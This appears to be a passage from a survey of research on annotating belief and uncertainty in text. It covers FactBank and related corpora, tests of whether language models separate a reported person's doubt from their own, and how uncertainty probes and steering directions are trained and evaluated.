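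Saurí and Pustejovsky tested DeFacto on 25 documents, using the events and source mentions from the manual annotation. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the program's labels that are right) and recall (the share of the correct labels that it finds). F1 was 0.80 over all labels and 0.70 when each of the five most common values counted equally. DeFacto's most frequent error was to assign CT+ (certain) when the source was uncommitted, which it did in 226 of 804 such cases. For example, it doesn't handle "if" clauses, which don't commit the author to anything.

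Relative clauses inside reports were hard for the human annotators too. In an invented example, "Mary says the bridge that the flood damaged is closed", it isn't obvious whether the speaker also vouches that the flood damaged the bridge. DeFacto assumes that both Mary and the speaker do. Removing this rule raised the scores for some values and lowered them for others.

### Schemes that leave out the holder

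Much of the research on hedging uses a simpler annotation, which marks the hedge and the stretch of text it applies to, called its scope. BioScope, published in 2008, does this for more than 20,000 sentences from biomedical texts, and also marks negations. The CoNLL-2010 shared task, a competition to build systems that detect hedges and their scope, used part of BioScope as data. In "Mary thinks the bridge may be closed", such a scheme can mark "may" and the words it applies to, but cannot record that the uncertainty is Mary's. It also doesn't record the resulting degree of certainty, so "may" would be marked the same way after "denies" as after "suspects". This loses less information in a research article, where most hedges are presumably the writers' own, than it would in a news report.

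Other datasets record the degree of certainty, but only for the author. Rudinger, White and Van Durme (2018), in *Neural models of factuality*, trained networks on several of these datasets and on FactBank, from which they kept only the author's view. For a sentence such as "Mary says the bridge is closed", this keeps the author's Uu and discards Mary's CT+.

Rudinger and colleagues' own dataset, UDS-IH2, covers 27,289 events and adds another holder, the annotator. Annotators stated whether the event had happened according to the author, and then rated their confidence in that answer from 0 to 4. Rudinger and colleagues multiplied the average confidence by 3/4 and made the result negative if the event was judged not to have happened, giving a scale from −3 to 3. A score near zero can therefore mean that the author hedged or that the annotators found the sentence hard to interpret. A probe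 trained on these scores would partly learn the annotators' uncertainty.

CommitmentBank (de Marneffe, Simons and Tonhauser, 2019) collects natural passages in which a clause is embedded under a verb such as "think" or "know". Readers judge how committed the speaker is to that clause. The corpus is designed to study projection, in which the speaker remains committed to the clause even when the verb above it is negated or questioned, as with "doesn't know that". It is useful for testing whether a probe tracks the speaker's commitment to a clause under an attitude verb, but it doesn't record how committed the verb's subject is. Because the labels come from ordinary readers, they can also reflect the surrounding passage, which FactBank's annotators had to ignore.

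### Language models on author belief and nested belief

Murzaku and Rambow (2025), in *Zero-Shot Belief*, tested whether language models can produce FactBank's labels from written instructions, without training on the corpus. In their example, "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers", the model has to:

1. find the events, "said" and "phasing";
2. find the sources, the author and Trurit;
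3. label each event for each source, so that "phasing" is unknown for the author and true for Trurit.

In one version of the test, each model did the whole task itself. In the other, a smaller network trained on FactBank found the events first, which improved the results of all seven models. The table gives F1 in per cent for this second version, on 280 sentences. "Author" covers the labels for the author's view, and "nested" covers the labels for the views of reported people and organisations.

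| Model | Author | Nested |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 78.9 | 19.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.6 | 25.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.6 | 21.4 |
| o3-mini | 75.2 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 22.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.0 | 19.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.3 | 18.2 |

The best model on author belief beat the previous record of 76.6, set by a model trained specifically for the task. No model scored far above 25 on nested belief. A higher score on one task did not always mean a higher score on the other, as Llama 3.3 scored 13 points below o1 on author belief but slightly above it on nested belief.

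An answer counts as correct only if the event, the source and the label all match FactBank, whose conventions are peculiar, so the scores don't show that the models could tell what Mary believes only a quarter of the time. In the example, for instance, the source is the single word "Inc." Murzaku and Rambow had GPT-4o convert the models' names for sources into FactBank's format, which raised R1's nested score from 17.5 to 25.3. When they instead checked each name against the correct answer, the score rose only to 27.1, so naming conventions explain at most part of the problem.

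They also classified R1's 326 nested errors. In 123 cases the model gave the wrong source, confusing who held the belief. They report that it most often named the author instead of the reported person. In another 77 cases the model missed an event, which has little to do with belief. The remaining 126 were wrong labels and words that FactBank doesn't count as events.

Some of the wrong labels may come from flaws in the test. The prompt told the models to use one label for "might", "could" and "likely", although FactBank separates possible from probable. Murzaku and Rambow also attribute some errors to FactBank treating Mary as uncommitted in "Mary said it will happen", but Saurí's guidelines give AT&T the value CT+ in "AT&T said it would double its assets". The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the scores are a poor guide to what current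 models can do.

### What a probing study can take from natural corpora

FactBank is useful for studying probes because its sentences contain the constructions people use, including ones a researcher might not think of, such as hedges under "deny". It also has 13,506 labels for its 9,488 events, so for many events a researcher can compare two holders within the same sentence. One could train a probe on the author's labels and another on the reported person's, using the same hidden states, and test whether each probe predicts the labels it was trained on better than the other set.

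Even then, the two probes might only be detecting different words. After "said", the author is almost always uncommitted to the reported claim, so one probe could predict the author's label by detecting "said", while the other could predict the reported person's label by detecting "may". Ruling this out requires pairs of sentences in which the two holders' attitudes are swapped. Such pairs are rare in news reports, so researchers have to construct them.

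Doubt is also surprisingly rare. The part of FactBank that Saurí and Pustejovsky used to test DeFacto has 2,192 labels, distributed as follows:

| Value | Labels |
|---|---|
| CT+ | 1,276 |
| Uu | 804 |
| CT− | 51 |
| PS+ | 33 |
| PR+ | 25 |
| PS− | 2 |
| CTu | 1 |
| PR− | 0 |

Only 60 labels, or 2.7%, are probable or possible. None is PR−, the value that fits "Mary doubts that the bridge is closed". A researcher could get more examples by counting Uu as uncertain, but 93% of the "uncertain" labels would then be Uu, many of them assigned to authors who only report what somebody else said. A probe could reach a high AUROC on such data by separating reported claims from plain assertions, without representing anyone's doubt.

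The labels for doubt are also the least reliable. When Saurí and Pustejovsky scored one annotator's labels against another's, F1 was 0.93 for CT+ and 0.88 for Uu, but 0.57 for PR+, 0.56 for PS+ and 0.46 for PR−. If a probe's label differs from FactBank's on whether Mary finds something probable, a second annotator's label might well have differed too.

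## Whether language models keep a reported person's doubt apart from their own opinion

The models that Murzaku and Rambow tested often assigned a belief to the wrong holder. A model can also pick the right holder but misjudge how certain that person is, because its own opinion of p affects the answer. ChatGPT's headlines about climate change and vaccines seemed to show this effect, but two headlines are too few to establish how large or common it is. Belem and colleagues measured it in a controlled experiment.

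### Turning somebody else's hedge into a number

Every test sentence had the form "[Name] believes it is [expression] that [statement]", such as "Olga believes it is probable that her boss owns a blue car." The question asked for the probability of the statement from Olga's perspective, as a number from 0 to 100. The 14 expressions ranged from "almost certain" to "highly unlikely" and included "possible", "uncertain" and "doubtful".

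The first 60 statements were like the one about the car, which no outsider can check. Ninety-four people each rated 28 sentences, two for each expression. The distribution of the resulting 188 answers per expression served as the standard for what that expression usually means.

The main measure, proportional agreement, is the percentage of those answers that match a given response. For example, if 30% of people answered 70 for "likely" and 10% answered 80, a response of 70 scores 30 and a response of 80 scores 10. Always giving the most common answer would produce the highest possible average score, 27.6. Individual people averaged 17.6, because they disagree about what the words mean.

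Belem and colleagues then gave the task to ten models, and repeated it with 60 statements that a reader can check, such as "the nearest planet to the sun is Mercury". They wrote two statements from each of 30 easy trivia questions, one with the correct answer and one with a wrong answer. A separate group of 89 people rated them.

| | Agreement, uncheckable statements | Agreement, checkable statements |
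|---|---|---|
| Individual people | 17.6 | 16.7 |
| Gemini | 25.4 | 21.3 |
| GPT-4 | 24.4 | 22.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 23.6 | 18.9 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 21.8 | 18.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 21.8 | 15.2 |
| ChatGPT | 19.7 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o | 18.9 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| OLMo 7B | 11.1 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2B | 8.1 | 5.3 |

On the uncheckable statements, seven of the ten models scored significantly higher than individual people. The measure rewards the most common answer, and most of the models gave about the same number each time they saw an expression, so their higher scores don't mean that they understand hedges better than people do.

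The scores also don't show that a model identifies whose doubt it is rating, because Olga is the only person in the sentence with an attitude to the claim. A model that converted "probable" into a number without using "Olga believes" would score just as well.

### Why a shift between true and false statements is a leak

Agreement dropped by an average of 4.3 points on the checkable statements, compared with 0.9 for people. Across the six best-scoring models, the average answer was also 7.0 points lower for false statements than for true ones.

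"Olga believes it is likely that the nearest planet to the sun is Mercury" and the same sentence with "Mars" report the same degree of belief. Neither sentence indicates which claim is true, so the model can get that only from its own knowledge. If the numbers it gives for Olga's belief differ systematically between true and false claims, its own opinion has influenced them. The models did have opinions on these statements, since four of them judged between 83% and 100% of the true and false statements correctly when Belem and colleagues asked them directly.

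Most people know that Mercury is nearest to the sun, so Olga is more likely to be confident about Mercury than about Mars. This could justify part of the shift, but "likely" already states how confident she is, and the human participants, who could have reasoned the same way, shifted much less.

The defence works better for "possible", where the gap was 49.5 points. Someone who considers a claim possible has only declined to rule it out, so the reader has to guess how confident they are. For "uncertain", most models had a gap of around 5.7 points. If the 49.5 is an average over the same six models, "possible" accounts for half of the overall gap, since each of the 14 expressions has equal weight and 49.5/14 is about 3.5. The other 13 would then have an average gap of only 3.7 points, so the leak would be real but small for most hedges and very large for "possible".

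The models could have learned this error from the prompt. It included two worked examples, and in both the person's view agreed with the facts (Kathleen, for instance, considered it impossible that the Sun orbits the Earth). However, Belem and colleagues tried other combinations with ChatGPT, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the answers barely changed.

The gap also appeared with 400 statements from school science questions, where it ranged from 5.9 to 17.3 points in nine of the ten models. The main results use only each model's most probable answer. Taking the probabilities of other answers into account gave gaps of 11.4 points for GPT-4o, 11.7 for GPT-4 and 27.9 for ChatGPT. The evidence is weakest for OLMo and Gemma, whose gaps on the original 60 statements were not statistically significant. These two models also did not consistently give higher numbers to more confident expressions, so they could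 hardly do the task.

Averaging over true and false statements can hide the effect of a model's own opinion on how it reads a reported person's doubt. GPT-4's average answer for each expression was 4.6 points from the human average on uncheckable statements and 3.8 points on checkable ones, even though its agreement score was lower on the checkable ones. Presumably its answers were too high for true statements and too low for false ones, so the errors cancelled out. A probe for a reported person's doubt could pass a test for the same reason, unless the researcher scores true and false statements separately.

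All ten models date from the first half of 2024 or earlier, and the gap may be much larger or smaller in current ones. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes the bias but studies the probability words on their own, without a reported person or a statement, so its results don't show whether newer models still have it.

### One blended estimate or two separate ones

A simple formula can produce such a shift:

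r = (1 − λ)m + λb

Here r is the model's answer, m is the number the hedge suggests, b is the model's own probability for the statement, and λ is the weight of the model's own opinion. With invented values of m = 70 and λ = 0.07, the answer is 72.1 if the model is certain the statement is true (b = 100) and 65.1 if it is certain the statement is false (b = 0), a gap of 7 points.

A network could compute this in two ways. It could keep m and b apart through most of its layers and mix them only when it produces the number, or it could form a single estimate of the statement's plausibility that already mixes Olga's hedge with its own knowledge. Both would give the same answers, so Belem and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish between them. In the first case, a probe could recover Olga's confidence even though the model's answer is biased, but in the second, a probe on the blended estimate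 would inherit the bias.

The model's opinion about Mercury or Mars can't affect a probe's reading at "probable", because that word comes before the statement. For the same reason, the hidden state at that word can't reflect what Olga considers probable, so the probe can detect the hedge but not her doubt about a particular proposition.

### Choosing between "know", "believe" and "doubt"

Stories about false beliefs are another way to separate a model's knowledge from someone else's. *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) uses 30 of them to test how models choose attitude verbs. In one story, Ella and Hunter are on a patio with a pear in a bottle. Ella leaves, and Hunter moves the pear to an envelope. The model then completes sentences such as "I _ Ella will look for the pear in the envelope" with "know", "believe" or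 "doubt".

The right answer is "doubt", because Ella still thinks the pear is in the bottle. A model that attributed its own knowledge to her would choose one of the other verbs. But the test concerns the narrator's doubt about what Ella will do, because the missing verb describes the narrator's certainty. Ella herself isn't in doubt about anything.

Li and colleagues wrote eight statements for each story: two about where the object was before, two about where it is now and, for each of two characters, two about where that character will look. Only one statement in each pair fits the story. The correct word is "know" for a supported fact, "believe" for a supported prediction about a character, and "doubt" for anything the story doesn't support. The models answered each question in three formats, choosing a word, a numbered word or a numbered sentence.

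| Model | Single answers correct (%) | Both answers in a pair correct (%) | All eight correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.8 | 54.2 | 0 |
| Qwen2 72B | 62.5 | 42.2 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.1 | 40.3 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 60.8 | 46.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | 56.9 | 38.6 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.9 | 16.1 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.3 | 28.9 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.4 | 12.2 | 0 |

Random guessing would get 33% of single answers and 11% of pairs right, so Llama 3.1 8B was barely better than chance. The results for pairs are more informative, because a model can raise its score on single answers by favouring one verb. The four small models did better when the answer was "know" or "believe", while the two large Llama models did better when it was "doubt".

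All four model families were much more accurate on facts than on predictions about characters. Models that confused Ella's beliefs with their own knowledge would show this gap, but the scoring could also explain it. Someone who saw Ella leave before the pear moved could reasonably say "I know Ella will look for the pear in the bottle", but that answer counts as wrong. Li and colleagues didn't test people on these questions, but infer from earlier studies of children and adults that adults would do well.

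Their other experiment didn't involve a character's beliefs. A toy is in one of three boxes, and the model has to say whether it "may" or "has to" be in the blue one. "May" is correct if the story rules out one of the other boxes, and "has to" if it rules out both. Qwen2.5 72B got 95.3% right and Llama 3.1 70B 91.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Most models did better on "has to" than on "may", so they were better at recognising that only one possibility remained than at recognising uncertainty.

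### Predicting how unsure people are from what they say

In real conversations, people rarely say how likely they think something is, so listeners have to infer it. In *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind*, Sicilia and Alikhani (2025) tested eight models on three collections of dialogues: negotiations over camping supplies, video calls between strangers, and chats with a booking service. Participants in the negotiations had rated their satisfaction, and those in the calls had rated how much they liked each other. For the booking chats, crowd workers had judged how satisfied the customer was.

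Sicilia and Alikhani converted these ratings into probabilities and asked the models, for example, how certain a participant was of being more satisfied "than would occur by chance". The measure of success was the share of variance explained:

R² = 1 − Σ(P − P̂)² / Σ(P − P̄)²

P is a participant's converted rating, P̂ is the model's prediction, and P̄ is the average rating in the training data. Always predicting the average gives 0%, doing worse than that gives a negative value, and perfect predictions give 100%.

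The models' unadjusted predictions explained an average of −370% of the variance in ratings, meaning their squared error was nearly five times that of always predicting the average. Fitting a straight line from predictions to ratings, with 100 examples, raised this to 1.5%. The best result for any model on one collection was GPT-4o's 6.8% on the booking chats. On the calls between strangers, the models averaged 0.5%. Participants' own guesses about how much their partner liked them weren't much better, explaining 2.7% after the same adjustment, which suggests that the conversations contain little of the required information.

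The low numbers are therefore weak evidence that models can't recognise doubt. The ratings also don't really measure doubt. Someone who gives a conversation three out of five may be certain it was mediocre, but the conversion turns that rating into a moderate probability of being satisfied.

A harder task in the same study is more relevant to whether models keep different people's uncertainty apart. For two people A and C in a video call, the model had to predict the difference between A's confidence that C likes A and the actual probability that C does. The models' predictions clustered near zero, while the real differences varied widely. Sicilia and Alikhani suggest that the models fail to distinguish the two people's perspectives. A model would produce this pattern if it estimated how well the call went and used that estimate for both people. But the difference also combines the errors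 of two poor predictions. Even the best method, trained on the models' internal activations for both questions, explained just 0.3% of the variance. Sicilia and Alikhani caution that predictions from natural dialogues can rely on incidental cues instead of anyone's state of mind.

### Moore's paradox as a test of who is committed to a claim

Moore's sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe it" is absurd only when someone asserts it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, used sentences like this to test whether models take into account what an assertion commits the speaker to. They tested 12 models: four versions of Qwen3.5, four of K2-Horizon, three of Gemma 4, and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each model answered both with and without writing out its reasoning first.

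The researchers turned each of 200 propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", into three sentences by adding different endings. "But I don't believe that" made a Moorean sentence, "but that's okay" a coherent one, and "but it isn't" a contradiction. They told each model that a woman called Robin had sincerely made the statement and asked whether it made sense. Like people, all models except Claude Haiku 5.5 with reasoning ranked the Moorean sentences below the coherent ones and above the contradictions. Rewording the second half of a Moorean sentence, or inserting a remark about another gate, generally didn't make it more acceptable to the models, so they weren't just recognising a memorised string.

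Zheng and colleagues then put the same sentence in a different situation. A teacher asks Robin to read a line from her worksheet, "The side gate is closed", and add a comment. Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." She is only reading the first half aloud, so she isn't committed to it. Acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without, compared with 6 and 15 points for the coherent sentence.

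To check whether the classroom scene made any odd remark seem acceptable, Zheng and colleagues had Robin say, "It's my turn, but I don't believe that," in the same scene. The first half of this sentence isn't on her worksheet, and acceptance fell by only 4 points with reasoning and rose by only 10 without. The models' answers therefore depended on which words Robin was reading. A detector for the phrase "I don't believe" couldn't produce this pattern, because the phrase is the same in every version. However, the test doesn't involve the models' own opinions, because they have no information about the gate beyond the story.

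Zheng and colleagues then asked whether the models reach such judgements by working out what Robin would say. In the Rational Speech Act framework, a theory of how people interpret each other, a listener asks which situations would lead a speaker to choose the sentence:

L(s | u) ∝ P(s) · S(u | s)

S(u | s) is the probability that Robin says sentence u in situation s, where s includes the facts, her evidence, her beliefs and whether she is asserting anything. P(s) is how common s is, and L(s | u) is how likely s is given that she said u. If Robin would never say u in a situation, hearing u rules that situation out, however common it is.

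The researchers described 12 situations to each model and asked for ratings from 0 to 10. To get S, they asked how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in a given situation. To get L, they asked how likely each situation was after she had said one of the sentences. They use "speaker" for the model's prediction of Robin's words, not for anything the model would say about itself.

The two sets of ratings often conflicted. Suppose Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe, but her fear makes her believe that it isn't. Most models predicted that she would say it wasn't safe and would not say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe that." Yet when given a Moorean sentence and asked about its origin, many accepted this kind of situation. Without reasoning, models accepted between 2% and 34% of situations as listeners even though their own predictions excluded the sentence,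 depending on the model family. With reasoning, the share rose to between 27% and 58%.

Some of these conflicts may come from the cut-off for what Robin "would not say", which varied between 0.04 and 0.15 across models. For example, a model might give the Moorean sentence a probability of 0.04 in the skywalk situation and 0.01 in each of three other situations, with all four situations equally common. The formula then makes the skywalk situation the most likely explanation, with a probability of 0.04/0.07, or about 0.57. But with a cut-off of 0.10, the study would count 0.04 as "would not say" and record a mismatch, even though the model's answers are consistent.

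Zheng and colleagues also had another language model label the steps in 1,741 of the models' written reasoning traces. When the Moorean sentence had no special context, the models rejected it in 70% of the traces by citing a rule, either naming Moore's paradox or stating that sincere assertion implies belief. No trace contained reasoning from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could assert. The researchers conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences. They don't treat the traces as proof of how the models work internally, since written reasoning can differ from the computation behind an answer. When a model answers without written reasoning, evidence about how it represents Robin's beliefs has to come from its activations.

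## How uncertainty probes are trained and whose uncertainty their labels record

To train a probe on a model's activations, a researcher needs a label for every example. Ji and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, "When did McDonald's sell 1 million burgers?", and the model answered that it couldn't verify the date. The label for this example could record whether the answer openly expresses doubt, which it does. It could instead record how much the model's answers vary in meaning; ten more answers, sampled at random, fell into five groups with different meanings. Or it could record whether the answer is correct, which it isn't, because it gives no date.

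| Label | How researchers obtain it | Whose uncertainty it records |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed doubt | A second model rates how doubtful the answer sounds | The model's, as the speaker of the answer |
| Semantic entropy | They sample several answers and measure how widely the meanings scatter | The model's, however it words its answers |
| Correctness | They compare the answer with a reference answer | Nobody's |

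The training data usually consist of plain factual questions that include no opinion about the answer from the user or anyone else. Only the model's uncertainty varies, so a probe that responds to anyone's doubt can fit the labels as well as one that responds only to the model's.

### Doubt expressed in the answer

Ji and colleagues write their listener-based measure of doubt, which they call verbal uncertainty, as a formula for an utterance U in a context C:

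VU(U | C) = 1 − Pr(P | U, C)

P is the proposition that the answer puts forward, and Pr is the probability a listener gives it. Suppose someone asks for the 29th largest city in England. "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" convinces a listener less than "Bournemouth" does, so it has a higher VU.

The formula is meant to measure the speaker's doubt, but it uses the listener's probability. This works only if the listener trusts the speaker and has no other information. A listener who already knows that Bournemouth is not the 29th largest city will give P a probability near zero even if the speaker answers "Bournemouth" without hedging, and the formula then yields strong doubt for a speaker who expressed none.

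In practice, a judge model replaces the listener. Llama 3.1 70B reads the question and the answer, and gives a decisiveness score from 0 to 1 for "how certain the language model is about the truthfulness of its generated answer". Its instructions are to use only the answer and to pay special attention to hedges. They include four scored examples, all about the episode of *Criminal Minds* in which a character becomes a profiler:

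- An answer that starts with "I think" scores 0.8.
- An answer with "I'm not really sure about this", "I think" and "may be" scores 0.6.
- An answer that flatly says it was either the first or the second episode of season 6 scores 0.5.
- An answer that says the model doesn't know which episode the user means scores 0.

The either/or answer's low score reflects vagueness more than doubt, because the answer contains no hedge and a model could be certain that one of the two episodes is right.

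To choose the questions for their direction r, Ji and colleagues told the model to hedge whenever it was unsure, sampled several answers to each question and averaged the judge's scores. They then compared the questions with the highest and lowest verbal uncertainty:

r = (mean of h(x) over uncertain questions) − (mean of h(x) over certain questions)

Here h(x) is the hidden state at the last token of question x. The model hasn't written any of its answer at that token, so r can't be detecting hedges in the answer, whereas a probe applied to text that contains hedges might be. But r could still reflect whatever makes a question hard, such as an obscure name.

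The choice of examples also affects what r represents. In one set of experiments, the certain questions had a VU of at most 0.05 and the uncertain ones had a VU of at least 0.9. Judging by the scored examples, even "I'm not really sure about this, but I think" has a VU of only about 0.4. The uncertain group must therefore consist mostly of questions the model declined to answer, so r may separate refusing from answering better than it separates "probably" from "possibly".

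**Steering.** When Ji and colleagues added r to the model's hidden states or subtracted it, they did so at every token while it answered:

h ← h + αr

Larger values of α, positive or negative, had larger effects on how doubtful the answers sounded. This held for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on three question sets (TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA), though Qwen was less sensitive. A direction computed from TriviaQA also worked on the other two sets.

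The same kind of judge chose the examples and scored the steered answers, so both steps could have measured some property other than doubt. Ji and colleagues therefore computed a second direction without the judge, by measuring how similar each answer was to stock phrases such as "My response would be a wild guess". Steering with the second direction had the same effect.

To reduce confident errors, they also added r when the model's semantic entropy was high but its answer sounded certain. The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered wrongly without sounding unsure. The control used random vectors of the same strength instead of r.

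| Questions | No steering | Random vectors | Steering with r |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 23.3 | 20.1 | 19.0 |
| NQ-Open | 40.2 | 35.2 | 26.2 |
| PopQA | 33.7 | 28.8 | 21.6 |

On TriviaQA, random vectors achieved about three quarters of the reduction, so most of it doesn't depend on using r specifically. On the other two sets, r did much better than random vectors. Refusals also rose, from 9.1% to 19.6% on NQ-Open, as one would expect if r partly represents declining to answer.

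These experiments show that r affects how doubtful the model sounds when it speaks for itself. No question involved anyone like Mary, so the experiments didn't test whether adding r would also make the model describe her as less certain.

### Telling the judge whose doubt to rate

Ji and colleagues' prompt specifies that the uncertainty is the language model's. Belem and colleagues asked for the probability of a statement from the perspective of a named person, Olga. In longer answers, such wording can change the label. Consider an invented answer, "Historians used to doubt it, but the yacht was certainly built in 1851." A judge asked how certain the model is should rate the answer as highly certain, but a judge asked how much uncertainty the text contains might rate it as less certain because of the word "doubt".

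If the prompt specifies whose certainty to score in "Mary is sure the bridge is closed, but I doubt it", the judge doesn't have to decide whether to trust Mary or the speaker. The score may still be inaccurate, because in Belem and colleagues' experiment the models' own opinions affected their answers about Olga.

The comparison with stock phrases does not specify whose uncertainty it measures. Ji and colleagues made two lists of phrases, one expressing the speaker's own ignorance, such as "I simply don't know", and the other expressing general ignorance, such as "Nobody knows". Directions based on either list were similar to the one based on the judge's scores, at least from the middle layers onwards. This similarity is only weak evidence that the model represents all doubt in the same way, whoever has it, because the two lists overlap (both include "I'm not aware of any definitive answer")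 and trivia questions have known answers, so the model was unlikely to write that nobody knows. When the data contain only one holder's uncertainty, it makes little difference whether the scoring method specifies the holder.

A judge can also mistake a badly formed answer for an uncertain one. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on difficult multiple-choice questions. On average, a judge's rating of the hedging in an answer separated right from wrong answers better than either the model's numerical statement of its uncertainty or the probability it assigned to the words of its answer. But small models often ignored the instructions or left out any expression of uncertainty, and the judge tended to rate such answers as highly uncertain. Many of these answers were also wrong, so the ratings raised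 the AUROC, the measure of this separation, even though the model had expressed no doubt. A probe trained on these ratings would partly learn to predict badly formed answers. Tao and colleagues checked their judge only in a small experiment.

### The spread of meaning across sampled answers

Ji and colleagues computed semantic entropy from ten answers per question, and put answers into the same group if each implied the other. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, then

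H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

For the question about McDonald's, the groups contained four, three, one, one and one answers:

H = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.42

The minimum is 0, when all ten answers mean the same, and the maximum is ln 10, or about 2.30, when no two mean the same. The grouping isn't perfect. The group of four contained refusals, but the group of three contained both 1954 and 1955.

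This label records the model's uncertainty even if every answer sounds certain. However, it measures uncertainty about the question rather than about the particular answer the user receives. Asked what chemists were trying to synthesise when one of them discovered the dye mauveine, Llama answered "quinoline". All ten sampled answers correctly said "quinine", so the entropy was 0 even though the answer given was wrong. Entropy can also be low because a model repeats the same mistake, as when Llama consistently calculated that a third divided by a half is 6.

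Refusals cause a different problem. When the question was which TV creatures ate Blue String Pudding, all ten answers said that the model didn't know. Since they meant the same thing, the entropy was again 0, the value for complete certainty. This lowers the correlation between semantic entropy and expressed doubt. The table sets the correlations already given for Llama 3.1 8B beside those for three other models:

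| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

PopQA asks about many little-known people and things. Llama 3.1 8B gave only refusals to 31% of PopQA questions and 1.4% of TriviaQA questions. The larger Llama refused much less often on PopQA and had a far higher correlation there. The correlations near zero therefore don't by themselves show that models sound sure when they are unsure.

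Sampling ten answers to every question takes a lot of compute. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues proposed semantic entropy probes, which predict from the model's hidden states whether the entropy will be high or low. Researchers still have to sample answers to train the probe, but not to use it. The probes are somewhat less accurate than the entropy itself. When Ji and colleagues used both methods to find Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers, a probe reading the last token of the question had an AUROC of 0.67 on TriviaQA (versus 0.79 for the entropy), 0.54 on NQ-Open (versus 0.65) and 0.70 on PopQA (versus 0.71).

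### How consistently a model's hedges match its confidence

A model might use "perhaps" differently from people and still use it consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence as the share of newly sampled answers that didn't contradict it. A hedge's internal confidence is the average confidence of all the sentences that contain it. For example, if a model wrote "I think" in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, the internal confidence of "I think" would be 0.8.

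Liu and Cohan then used these averages to predict the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge. The average error was 0.08 to 0.16 within a dataset, depending on the model, and 0.12 to 0.29 across datasets. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. "Probably" can therefore express noticeably different confidence in answers to trivia than in answers to other kinds of question.

The order of the hedges seemed more stable across datasets, but for most models this came largely from the difference between hedging and not hedging, since Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the expressions. With it included, the rank correlation across datasets was 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.88 for Qwen3 32B. Without it, the correlations dropped to 0.39 and 0.27. Some models, such as Qwen3 1.7B, were unaffected. Labels based on hedge strength are thus a poor substitute for labels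 of the model's own confidence, even when the sentence expresses only the model's uncertainty.

### Correctness of the answer

A correctness label doesn't record anyone's uncertainty, because an answer can be wrong even when the model, the user and Mary are all certain of it. Researchers still treat a correctness probe's output as confidence, because the logistic function turns the probe's score into an estimated probability that the answer is right. The probe's input can be a hidden state or any other measurement from inside the model. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 such inputs under the same conditions, including hidden states, output probabilities and attention (how strongly the model draws on each earlier token). The comparison used five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets of short-answer, yes/no or multiple-choice questions.

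Simple methods were hard to beat when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. Between 128 and 256 labelled answers were enough for useful results, and more complex probes improved results only slightly when given the strongest inputs. The first column of numbers below gives the average AUROC over all five models. The other two columns are for Qwen3 8B, with probes that Srey and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another.

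| Input to the probe | Same dataset | Other dataset, same format | Other format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Hidden state at the last token of the answer | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Attention to the prompt relative to the answer | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Internal variance consists of three numbers. Two measure how much the hidden state varies from layer to layer, and the third measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It was less accurate on familiar questions, but its accuracy barely fell when the format changed. The ranking differed for Gemma 3 12B, although hidden states and attention again lost much of their advantage.

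A probe that measures the model's confidence should work whether the model writes a name or chooses a letter. The sharp drop for hidden-state probes suggests that they mostly learned what wrong answers look like in one format.

On two multiple-choice datasets, asking the models for one sentence of reasoning before the answer generally made the probes less accurate than asking for the answer alone. Longer reasoning recovered part of the lost accuracy. The models' answers didn't become less accurate, so worse answers don't explain why the probes got worse at detecting errors. On mathematics problems, however, reasoning made both Gemma's answers and the probes more accurate.

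**Source of the labels.** Some studies label an answer as correct if it shares enough words with the reference answer. On SciQ, a set of science questions, one such measure agreed with a human annotator on 55% of answers, while a judge model agreed on 94%. Probes trained on the judge's labels also had the highest AUROCs, partly because Srey and colleagues treated those labels as the truth. The judge's agreement with the annotator is independent evidence that its labels are more accurate.

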